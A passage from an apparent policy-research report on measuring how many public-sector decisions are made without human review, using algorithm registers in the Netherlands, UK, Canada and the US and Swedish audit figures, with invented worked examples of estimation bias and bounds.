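Even with a good estimate of the total, the missing systems may differ from the registered ones. The 5 sterren-community's *Het 5 sterren-model voor transparante algoritmes* (2024), a white paper by Open State and its partners, warns of "transparency washing", in which an organisation publishes only its simplest or least impactful algorithms or keeps its descriptions vague on purpose. The white paper doesn't measure how often this happens. It also gives more innocent reasons for gaps. Smaller organisations may lack staff and money, and suppliers may not want to disclose how their products work.

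Agencies differ in which algorithms they choose to publish. NCG published the most essential of its four impactful algorithms first, which is the opposite of transparency washing. ACM told the ministry that it expected to publish another 10 to 20 algorithms, none of which it considered impactful, because it wanted to emphasise that it uses algorithms responsibly. That is reasonable, but if many agencies did the same, the register would fill up with systems that have little effect on anyone.

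The mix of organisations is uneven too. At the end of November 2024, 430 of the Dutch register's 609 records came from municipalities, according to the 5 sterren-community. Only 36 came from independent administrative bodies, which include UWV and the pensions agency SVB. These bodies handle benefits for large parts of the population, so missing records from them affect an estimate of unreviewed decisions more than missing records from small towns. In several countries, secrecy rules for policing, migration or fraud detection add gaps that better compliance wouldn't fill.

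For these reasons, a researcher cannot correct for missing systems simply by counting the registered systems that operate without human review and dividing by the register's coverage. The table shows an invented government with 1,000 systems, 200 of them sensitive.

| Type of system | All systems | Registered | All without review | Registered without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
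| Sensitive | 200 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 180 | 25 |

The register holds 21% of all systems, so dividing the 25 registered systems without human review by 0.21 gives an estimate of about 119 in total. The true number is 180. The estimate is too low because sensitive systems are less likely to be in the register and more likely to lack human review.

The estimate can also be too high. Agencies might let software settle routine cases and have officials check the sensitive ones. If half of the 800 routine systems and a tenth of the 200 sensitive ones had no review, the true number would be 420. The register would contain 101 of them, and scaling up would give about 481. A researcher who knows only that sensitive systems are missing therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

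Calculating each group separately gives the correct total in this example. The register covers 25% of the routine systems and 5% of the sensitive ones, so the total is 20 ÷ 0.25 + 5 ÷ 0.05 = 180. In practice, the researcher would need to know the coverage of each group, which requires a good outside list of sensitive systems. The estimate would also depend heavily on a few records, since one more sensitive system without review in the register would raise it by 20. If secrecy rules kept all the sensitive systems out of the register, the researcher would have no sensitive records to scale up.

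## Separating growth in registration from growth in use

The number of records in a register can rise because governments start using more systems or because agencies register more of the systems they already have. An identity connects the two:

R(t) = C(t) × N(t)

If N(t) is the number of systems in use at time t and C(t) is coverage, the share of those systems that appear in the register, then the number that appear is R(t) = C(t) × N(t). A 40% rise in R could therefore come from 40% more systems at constant coverage, or from 40% higher coverage of the same systems. R would also rise by 40% if coverage rose by 75% while the number of systems in use fell by a fifth (1.75 × 0.8 = 1.4). A register with 5% coverage could grow twentyfold by reaching full coverage, without any new system coming into use.

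In 2023 two Dutch members of parliament asked how many high-risk algorithms central government used. The state secretary, Van Huffelen (2023), replied in *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* that the government had no overview of these algorithms and that filling the register should provide one. But a register supplies only R, and getting from R to N requires an estimate of coverage from another source.

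### The dated counts

The Dutch register held 123 algorithms on 5 July 2023, the day of that reply. *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis dated that August, put the number at about 160. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties gave 675 for 1 January 2025, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) has monthly totals from July 2025.

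In May 2025 the Government Digital Service counted 59 British records, 53 of which it had added in the previous 12 months. About six therefore existed a year earlier, when the phased rollout of the mandate had just begun. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments, but a single count can't show growth. The American totals come from *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which compared three yearly editions of the inventory.

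| Source | Dated counts |
|---|---|
| Dutch register | 123 (July 2023), 675 (January 2025), 1,034 (July 2025), 1,450 (June 2026) |
| UK standard | About 6 (May 2024), 59 (May 2025), 125 (early 2026) |
| Canadian AIAs | 22 (August 2024) |
| US inventory | 710 (2023), 2,133 (2024), 3,611 (2025) |

The British count grew about twentyfold in under two years. The obvious explanation is the mandate, rather than a similar growth in the government's use of algorithms. But the mandate doesn't explain every record. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service published in the months before May 2025, ten came from local government and devolved administrations, which the mandate doesn't bind.

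American officials have been less careful to separate the two. In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (January 2025), wrote that agencies had more than doubled their AI use in a year. The number of reported uses had more than doubled, but the number of agencies reporting had also risen from 21 to 37. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 edition of the federal inventory were deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

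### Where the Dutch increase came from

The Dutch total equals the number of affiliated organisations multiplied by the average number of records for each.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,034 | 1,450 | +40% |
| Affiliated organisations | 471 | 513 | +9% |
| Records per affiliated organisation | 2.20 | 2.83 | +29% |

Neither the 9% nor the 29% isolates new use. An organisation that joins the register may have run the same software for a decade. One that affiliated years ago raises the average when it publishes its first record, even if that record describes an old system. This could keep happening, because in June 2026 about 85 of the 342 municipalities on the Algorithm Register's list had affiliated without publishing anything.

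The timing also suggests that agencies were registering algorithms they already used. The register gained 416 records over the period, 251 of them between September and December 2025. December was the busiest month, with 81, and no later month had more than 34. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of the year. The economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer in a letter that it also wanted each of its organisations to publish at least one impactful algorithm by then, if it had any. New use is unlikely to have peaked in December and dropped in January. The quieter months don't reliably measure new use either, because at least one other ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it would be registering impactful algorithms until the end of 2026.

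Much of the recent growth has little to do with decisions. Of the 237 records added between the ministry's December count and June 2026, 146 were categorised as "other algorithms". The thousandth record came from a small supervisory body for copyright organisations. Its secretary-director said in Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025) that the body hadn't yet integrated AI into its supervision and had registered a pilot. The pilot may well be new use, but it is hardly evidence that officials have stopped reviewing cases.

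For the Dutch tax administration, the agency's inventory gives a rough value for N as well as R. In one planning letter to the Tweede Kamer, the agency knew of 77 impactful algorithms and had published 13. In a later letter, it knew of 84 and had published 35 records covering 39 of them, because it had combined some. Between the letters, published records grew by 169% and known algorithms by 9%. Even the seven extra algorithms might be old ones that the first inventory missed.

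This evidence covers only one organisation, but it is the most direct available on the Dutch increase, and nearly all of that organisation's growth came from clearing a backlog. The customs service had identified 48 impactful algorithms and published them all. Any further rise in its records would be much better evidence of new use, since it says it has no backlog left.

### Dating systems by their start

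The most obvious fix is to count systems from the date they came into use instead of their registration date. The DWP fraud model from 2021 would then count from that year instead of from December 2025. This method needs a start date in nearly every record, but that field is optional in the Dutch register.

A record without a begin date doesn't show how long a system has been in use. The Algorithm Register's *Civil Affairs eServices* describes a system that checks residents' online requests to three municipalities and gives September 2023 as its begin date. The register's *Civil Affairs*, Gorinchem's record for a similar system, was last changed in July 2026 and has no begin date. The software company Centric was already offering municipalities a ready-made description of such a product in 2023, with the status "in use", so Gorinchem could have had its system for years or for weeks.

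The eight systems in this table are invented. The register opens in 2023, and agencies list only systems that are still running.

| System | In use from | Retired | Registered | Start date in record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2012 | – | 2023 | 2012 |
| B | 2016 | – | 2025 | 2016 |
| C | 2017 | 2022 | Never | – |
| D | 2019 | – | 2025 | 2019 |
| E | 2020 | 2024 | Never | – |
| F | 2022 | – | 2026 | 2022 |
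| G | 2024 | – | 2024 | 2024 |
| H | 2018 | – | 2026 | Empty |

At the end of 2026, a researcher uses the start dates to work out how many systems were running in earlier years.

| End of year | Actually in use | Registered by then | Reconstructed from start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

From 2023 to 2026, the number of registered systems rises from one to six, while the reconstruction rises only from four to five. That is a large improvement, but the reconstruction still shows growth although the true number never changed. Filling in H's date would add one system to every year and would not change the slope. The false growth in the reconstruction comes from C and E, which ended before anyone registered them.

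Reconstructing past use from the systems that still exist creates survivorship bias, because retired systems are left out. In American data, Das and colleagues matched 584 uses that agencies had deployed in 2024 to entries in the 2025 edition, and found that agencies had retired 80 of them, or 14%. Suppose that a government always has 100 systems and replaces 14% of them each year. Only about 47 of today's systems would have existed five years ago, so a reconstruction would show use doubling when it had been flat. The 14% rate covers a single year of AI projects. Rule-based programs, such as the Legal Aid Board's sampler from 2009, probably last longer, so the bias in the Dutch register may be smaller.

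Some retired systems stay listed. An older copy of the Algorithm Register includes one marked "out of use", and a Dutch municipality described in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) lists two decommissioned systems alongside 18 in use. These entries help account only for retirements since the registers opened.

Start dates can also be ambiguous. The algorithm marked "out of use" was built to detect forgotten luggage and later recognised rubbish left beside underground containers, so it arguably had two start dates. The agriculture ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its number of impactful algorithms would change partly because of technical redevelopment. If an agency rebuilds a 2010 program in 2026 and enters the new date, the automation will appear to have begun in 2026. Even an accurate start date doesn't show when officials stopped reviewing the cases.

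### Allowing for late reports

Counts for recent years are always incomplete at first because agencies take time to report. The first version of the US inventory for 2024, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, was current on 16 December. The Department of Justice updated the file on its *AI Inventory* page five weeks later. The first count was 1,757 uses and the final count was 2,133, so about 18% of the entries were missing at first.

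The growth rate depends on which 2024 count is used. Global Government Forum compared the 2025 total with the early 2024 count and reported a rise of 105%. The rise from the final 2024 count is 69%.

If the delay follows a stable pattern, a researcher can correct for it. In an invented example, agencies eventually register 40 systems that started in 2023, but only 10 of them, a quarter, by the end of that year. If agencies register 12 systems in 2026 that started that year, the corrected number for 2026 is 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48.

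The method requires each system's start date and date of first registration. The Algorithm Register's website displays only the date of the last change, so the date of first registration has to come from old copies of the register. The bigger weakness is that deadlines change the delay between a system's start and its registration. If a new mandate means that agencies now register half of their systems in the first year, the real number for 2026 is 24, and the corrected estimate is twice that. The method also can't count systems that nobody ever registers.

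### Following the same organisations

A researcher can remove growth that comes from new participants by following a fixed panel, a set of organisations that stays the same from year to year. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) gives figures for eleven selected agencies, which reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, a rise of 94%. The whole inventory tripled in the same period, so more than half of the increase came from agencies outside the panel.

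New participants, by contrast, can't explain much of the following year's growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the average large agency went from 114 uses to 211, an 85% increase, while the whole inventory grew by 69%. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, but all 11 small agencies together contributed only 60 uses.

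Tracking a fixed panel of organisations does not control for changes in how completely each one registers its algorithms. Brookings attributes some of the American growth to clearer reporting instructions, which would have raised the numbers even at agencies that had been in the inventory from the start. The Dutch tax administration would belong in any sensible panel, but its records nearly tripled because it registered a backlog.

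A better panel would include only organisations whose registers match a complete internal inventory, such as Dutch customs. Few organisations meet this standard, and they may automate differently from less diligent ones. Deciding which organisations belong in the panel can also be difficult. For example, the Dutch dashboard lists Enkhuizen, Stede Broec and Drechterland, the three municipalities in the civil affairs record, as unaffiliated with no records. A joint organisation presumably published the record for them, so a search by municipality would miss it.

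### Comparing saved copies

Comparing snapshots (saved copies of a whole register) from two dates shows which entries were added, deleted or edited, while comparing totals shows only the net change. The Dutch register's website offers a full download and a daily archive. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), the archive was working properly again in March 2024, so earlier copies may have gaps.

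American agencies revise their files after the official edition appears. The Environmental Protection Agency released its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026, but its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page offers a text version dated 7 April and a spreadsheet dated 4 May. In a July update, the Department of Homeland Security retired four uses, including a score that could affect how strict an individual's requirements were. A researcher relying on the combined government file published in April would still count those four uses.

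The main difficulty is linking the snapshots when records have no permanent number. Das and colleagues first paired American entries whose titles matched. They then scored the remaining pairs within each agency, giving 72% of the weight to the title, 20% to the description and 8% to the office, and checked the likely matches by hand. They accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as a match but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool". In total, they linked 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry from 2025.

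Among these matched uses, the number deployed fell from 584 to 579 in a year when the inventory grew by 69%. Over that year, 134 uses left the deployed stage and 129 entered it. Federal use of AI may still have grown, because the matched set excludes every new system. The other 2,279 entries in the 2025 edition could be new systems, old systems reported for the first time, or renamed systems, and the inventory has no field that distinguishes them.

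Deletions need the same caution, because an entry can disappear from the main file while staff still use the software every day. OMB lets agencies remove retired uses, but also earlier entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion. In 2025 it also moved common commercial AI to a separate list.

### Marking changes in the rules

When a government changes what agencies must report, a researcher should mark the date and not fit a single trend across it. In Britain, these dates include the start of each phase of the mandate and the introduction of a new template in May 2025. In February 2024, the Dutch ministry made version 1.0 of its standard compulsory for new records but let old ones keep their earlier format. That month it also introduced nine ready-made templates from suppliers, which made it easier for municipalities to register software they already had.

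Sometimes a break in the data leaves only one observation. The 2024 US inventory was the only one to include a question about whether systems acted without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of answers were "no".

A change in classification rules is easier to correct for if the same systems appear under both sets of rules. Brookings counts 351 American uses classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and 445 classed as high-impact in 2025, a rise of 27%, although the definition had become narrower. Among the uses that Das and colleagues matched across the two years, the number in these categories fell from 272 to 249.

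1. Dividing 249 by 272 gives about 0.92, the effect of the new rule on a fixed set of systems.
2. Multiplying the 351 uses from 2024 by this ratio gives about 321 under the 2025 rule.
3. The rise from 321 to 445 is about 39%, not 27%.

This illustrative correction assumes that the matched uses are typical and that none of them actually changed. It makes the two totals comparable, but the result still measures growth in registered uses and has all the same coverage problems.

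A change of name can also break a series. The US Department of Agriculture now calls its list an inventory of "super intelligence", so a program that searches government websites for "AI inventory" could wrongly record that the department had stopped publishing. The editions are also unevenly spaced. FedScoop reported that the first deadline for the 2025 inventory fell during a government shutdown. The combined file appeared 16 months after the first version of the previous one, so counting the growth between them as one year's growth makes the yearly rate too high.

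Canada is due to replace its first AI Register with a second by the end of 2026, according to Das and colleagues. Anyone who wants to compare the two should save the first register and its field definitions now.

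## Attaching decision volumes and setting bounds

After coding every record, estimating what is missing and allowing for backlogs, a researcher has a count of systems. The unreviewed share is a share of decisions, so each system also needs a decision volume, the v in the formula. Only the British register has a field that can hold one, and departments can withhold the figure. Most volumes have to come from statistics on the service that a system belongs to or from agencies that count their own automated decisions. Where neither exists, a researcher can still work out the lowest and highest possible share.

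### Linking assessments to services in Canada

Canada's federal government publishes a Service Inventory, which lists its services and the number of applications they receive each year. The inventory was first released in August 2018 and last changed in January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's open data portal. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *GC Service Inventory* has separate files for 2024 and for earlier years, so the application counts could form a time series.

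A number called the Service ID might link the volumes in the inventory to automated systems. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which revises the AIA's wording, has a field for it among the project details. A researcher would take the ID from an AIA, find it in the inventory and copy the volume. Two other questions would help turn that volume into a number of unreviewed decisions. These are whether the system makes the decision itself or supports an officer, and what proportion of clients it will apply to. The department answers the second by choosing one of five bands or "unknown".

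In a hypothetical example, a service receives 400,000 applications a year, one per client, and the department ticks "full automation" and "76 to 99%". The system therefore decides 304,000 to 396,000 applications a year. This range is useful for a single year but much less useful for measuring a trend, because the proportion could rise from 76% to 99% without the department having to change its answer.

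The link fails for the employment insurance model's AIA, which is a fair test of it. Employment and Social Development Canada used an older version of the questionnaire, which has no Service ID field. That version does have a field for a project number from the department's IT plan, but the department entered "N.A". A researcher could therefore match only on the name "Employment Insurance Program", which would presumably lead to the volume of applications for benefits, whereas the model handles recalculations of existing claims. The department's own figure of 300,000 recalculations a year is at least in the right unit.

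Other AIAs probably have the same gap. The previous version of the questionnaire remained available until 31 December 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so the link should work better for assessments started after that date.

Visitor visas are easier to link to a volume. The Government of Canada last modified the AIA for sorting overseas applications in January 2025, before the new wording, so it probably has no ID either. But the service can be matched by name, because *Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada*, a list of that department's services drawn from the inventory, includes "Temporary Resident Visa", the official name for a visitor visa. The volume is also available outside the inventory. The Government of Canada's *Key numbers on Canadian immigration* (2026) gives 1,530,125 visitor visa applications finalised since 1 January 2026, apparently up to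 the end of July. For a longer series, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Operational Processing* (2025) has monthly data.

For visas, a researcher can find v but not a. With a volume of 1.5 million, the estimate depends heavily on how closely officers look at the applications that the system has found eligible, which the volume does not measure.

Anyone using service statistics also has to check whether they count applications or decisions. Another 327,980 visitor visa applications were still waiting for a decision, so the number of applications received in a year can differ from the number officers decide that year.

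### Sweden's count of automated decisions

*Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, gives the best direct count. Auditors looked through the annual reports, websites and budget documents of about 70 agencies that handle many cases. They asked 20 of these whether they made automated decisions and sent a questionnaire to the 14 that said yes, 13 of which answered.

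In 2019 the 13 agencies made nearly 148 million decisions about people and companies. Of these, 137 million belonged to processes in which a computer can decide. Computers made 121 million of those decisions entirely on their own, which is 82% of the agencies' total.

Riksrevisionen counts a decision as automated when the system makes it without an official looking at the case, which is very close to the absence of human review as defined here. But when an automatic check stops a case, an official may fix the problem and return the case to the system, which then decides. An official who has corrected a sum on a tax return hasn't necessarily examined the return, so the number of unreviewed decisions could be somewhat higher than 121 million.

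The total is rough because agencies don't normally compile the number of decisions they make and had to estimate it. The auditors also accept that they may have missed some agencies, and they left out municipalities. Still, the result is hard to overturn. Even if every decision by the other public bodies had human review, those bodies would have had to make more than 94 million decisions, about nine per inhabitant, to bring the unreviewed share for the whole Swedish public sector below half.

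None of the 121 million decisions involved AI, according to Riksrevisionen, so a register limited to AI could have been complete and correct without recording any of them.

For change over time, the audit has figures on three services.

| Service | Share decided entirely by computer | Decisions in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 28% (2014), 56% (2019) | 3.3 million |
| Annual income tax | 86.9% (2015), 88.4% (2018), 89.7% (2019) | 6.7 million |
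| Driving licence permits | 56% (2019) | 353,000 |

(The tax percentages include sole traders, and the 6.7 million doesn't.)

Parental benefit is the best of these series because it starts in the year the agency automated the process and uses one definition throughout. The share doubled in five years, but a register entry with the begin date January 2014 would not have shown that increase. The system never refuses an application, even in part, so every unreviewed decision gave parents what they had applied for.

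The tax figures rose at least partly because the proportion of people filing online went from 69% in 2014 to 83% in 2019. The tax agency estimates that paper returns have five times as many formal errors as online ones, such as wrong sums, and an official has to deal with those. So a change in taxpayers' habits can also raise the unreviewed fraction.

The three services in these series made about 10.4 million decisions in 2019, only 7% of the 148 million made by the 13 agencies. Even the doubling in parental benefit, applied to the 2019 volume, adds only about 920,000 unreviewed decisions, or 0.6% of that total.

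It is uncertain whether Sweden will get more such series. The tax agency doesn't track its percentage regularly and only calculated it because the auditors asked. The government has since told the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, to report changes in its automation rate. Försäkringskassan responds in *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026) that it has no fixed definition of that rate, but it reports that the number of automated decisions has risen for child benefit and parental benefit. It sees limited room for more automation, partly because its IT systems are old and partly because it has already automated the highest-volume benefits.

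### A few mass processes

Sweden's social insurance, tax and transport agencies made 80% of the automated decisions in the Swedish total, in 46 of the 112 processes. Decisions can also be concentrated within a single agency. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, counted 21.5 million decisions in its annual report for 2025, and three benefits account for 78% of them.

| Benefit | Decisions in 2025 | Share of decisions | Share of administrative costs |
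|---|---|---|---|
| Dental care support | 9,486,646 | 44% | 2.6% |
| Temporary parental benefit (mainly for care of a sick child) | 4,227,069 | 20% | 6.0% |
| Parental benefit | 2,987,748 | 14% | 5.3% |
| Sickness benefit | 554,105 closed cases | 3% | 37.3% |
| Assistance allowance for disabled people | 5,614 | 0.03% | 3.7% |

If a researcher codes all dental support decisions as reviewed when none were, the estimate for the agency is wrong by 44 percentage points. The same mistake with the assistance allowance shifts it by 0.03 points. Researchers should therefore check codes in proportion to decision volumes, spending most of their time on perhaps ten services and very little on the hundreds of small systems that fill most registers.

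The cost column provides a crude check on claims of human review. Dental support cost about 32 kronor per decision to administer, including IT. If an official costs 500 kronor an hour (an assumed figure), 32 kronor pays for less than four minutes of work, even if none of it goes to IT. This makes it doubtful that someone carefully examines every dental case. Sickness benefit cost over 7,700 kronor per closed case, which could pay for plenty of review time but doesn't prove that any review took place.

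Volumes also depend heavily on what counts as a decision. Försäkringskassan made 511,050 decisions on child benefit in 2025 but 33.1 million payments. Counting payments instead would make child benefit more than half of the agency's total.

Averages across systems are misleading for the same reason. Riksrevisionen reported 137 million decisions in automated processes, of which computers made 121 million, or 88%, so officials made about 12%. Yet it concluded that officials decide just under a third of all cases, because computers make 69% of the decisions in the average process. That average gives a process with a few thousand cases the same weight as one with millions.

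Trends in the number of automated processes can be misleading in the same way. Of the processes with a known start date, agencies automated 13 before 2000 and 97 in the next two decades. The total appears to have grown more than eightfold, before allowing for old processes that have since disappeared. But the oldest processes generally handle more decisions each, so the number of unreviewed decisions must have grown much less than eightfold.

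### The lowest and highest possible share

Outside Sweden, a researcher will usually know how some decisions are made and have no idea about the rest. It is tempting to fill the gap with a guess. The alternative is to calculate the share twice, first as if every unknown decision had human review and then as if none did:

lowest share = known unreviewed decisions ÷ all decisions

highest share = (all decisions − known reviewed decisions) ÷ all decisions

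Economists call this approach partial identification. The figures below are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10 million | 10 million |
| Known to be unreviewed | 2 million | 2.6 million |
| Known to be reviewed | 1 million | 0.8 million |
| Unknown | 7 million | 6.6 million |
| Lowest possible share | 20% | 26% |
| Highest possible share | 90% | 92% |

The data don't show whether the share rose or fell, even though both ends of the range went up. It could have fallen 64 points, from 90% to 26%, or risen 72 points, from 20% to 92%.

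Two shortcuts would still produce an increase. Leaving out the unknown decisions gives 67% in year one and 76% in year two, but this assumes that the unknown decisions resemble the known ones. The midpoints of the ranges also rise, from 55% to 59%, but there is no reason to think the middle of a range is more likely than its ends.

It is certain whether the share of unreviewed decisions rose or fell only if the two years' ranges don't overlap. A real rise of six percentage points will show only if, among the decisions whose review status is unknown, the reviewed ones in year one and the unreviewed ones in year two add up to less than 6% of a year's decisions. With ten million decisions a year, that is 600,000. In the example, the review status of 13.6 million decisions is unknown over the two years.

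The range gets even wider if the total is uncertain. If the government made between 9 and 12 million decisions in year one, the share could be anywhere from 17% to 92%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

One option is to assume that p, the unreviewed fraction of the unknown part, is the same in both years. The unreviewed share is then 20% + 70% × p in year one and 26% + 66% × p in year two. Whatever the value of p, the share rises by between 2 and 6 percentage points.

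That is much narrower than −64 to +72, but nearly all of the narrowing comes from the assumption. If p can fall by just over three points between the years, the share might have fallen too. Three points is a small change compared with Swedish parental benefit, where the fraction moved by more than five points a year on average, although it moved upwards and the process was newly automated.

A researcher could instead assume that offices never return to human review once they have dropped it. If the mix of services also stays the same, the share of decisions made without human review can't fall. But the direction of any change then comes from the assumption, not the data. The assumption is also doubtful, because courts and regulators are pressing agencies to put officials back into the process.

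Facts about particular decisions are a safer basis for setting bounds. The Swedish parental benefit system can't refuse anyone, and Swedish tax rules require a reassessment to name the official who decided it. If 1.5 million of the unknown decisions in year one are refusals, and only officials can refuse, the highest possible share of decisions made without human review falls from 90% to 75%. This limit holds only if the officials actually review the refusals.

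### Data that narrow it further

Because a few services make most decisions, asking the largest ones first narrows the range quickly. In the example, suppose three services make 5 million of the 7 million unknown decisions, and their agencies report that 4.5 million went unreviewed. The range for year one shrinks to 65–85%. If the same services report 4.7 million unreviewed decisions out of 5 million in year two, the range becomes 73–89%.

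The change could still be anything from −12 to +24 points. Estimating a trend takes a good deal more answers than the three that are enough for a decent estimate of the level.

A random sample of decisions would supply the missing information. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 of the unknown decisions each year, check the case files and logs, and find that 60% of the first sample and 62% of the second had no human review. The estimated overall share is then 62% in year one and 67% in year two, each give or take about 2 points. The rise is about 5 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 8). Unlike the earlier estimates in this example, this one shows the direction of change without an assumption about how p behaves.

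Sampling needs access to the files, so in practice an audit office or a regulator would have to do it. At half an hour per file, 1,000 files take 500 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Some files will be impossible to classify, and the same bounds apply to them. If auditors can't tell what happened in 100 of the 1,000 cases, the range for the total widens by 7 points. A simple random sample would consist almost entirely of mass decisions, so anyone studying asylum or disability benefits would need a separate sample for each.

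Asking the people who received the decisions wouldn't work, though it would be cheaper. Riksrevisionen cites research in which only 20% of citizens knew that the public sector makes automated decisions, and six of the 13 agencies don't tell people about them.

The other remedy is to make agencies report every year how many decisions a service made and how many of them had no human review. The form should define human review next to the second number. Otherwise each agency will report on an automation rate that nobody has defined, as the Swedish social insurance agency has to do now.

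The work involved depends on what the agency already records. A large benefits office with a modern case system can probably extract both numbers with one query, and Försäkringskassan already publishes the first for each major benefit. An agency with old software may have to build the count from scratch. Figures for past years are harder to reconstruct. When Riksrevisionen asked agencies about costs and staffing over ten years, the answers were so uncertain that the auditors didn't use them. Starting with the current year and asking the same question in later years makes more sense.

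Agencies will still object, with some reason. Försäkringskassan warns that tasks the government adds without matching funding displace ordinary work and planned improvements. A minimum volume would limit the burden. If only services with at least 10,000 decisions a year had to report, Försäkringskassan would drop the assistance allowance from its table, and its total would hardly change. But the allowance paid out 31 billion kronor to about 14,000 people in 2025, or over 2 million kronor each. When decisions involve that much money, the second number is worth having even if there are few of them, and counting 5,614 cases can't be very expensive.

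It would be better to attach both numbers to the service than to the algorithm. A volume field in the Dutch register would cover only the systems that organisations have registered. A field in a list of services, such as Canada's inventory, would also capture decisions made by old rule-based programs that no AI register covers, and it would count each decision once even if several systems contributed to it. Agencies might still withhold the figures, arguing that fraudsters could exploit them, as DWP did with the scale of its fraud model. That argument is much weaker for a yearly total rounded to the nearest 10,000, which wouldn't help a fraudster predict which claims an official will open.
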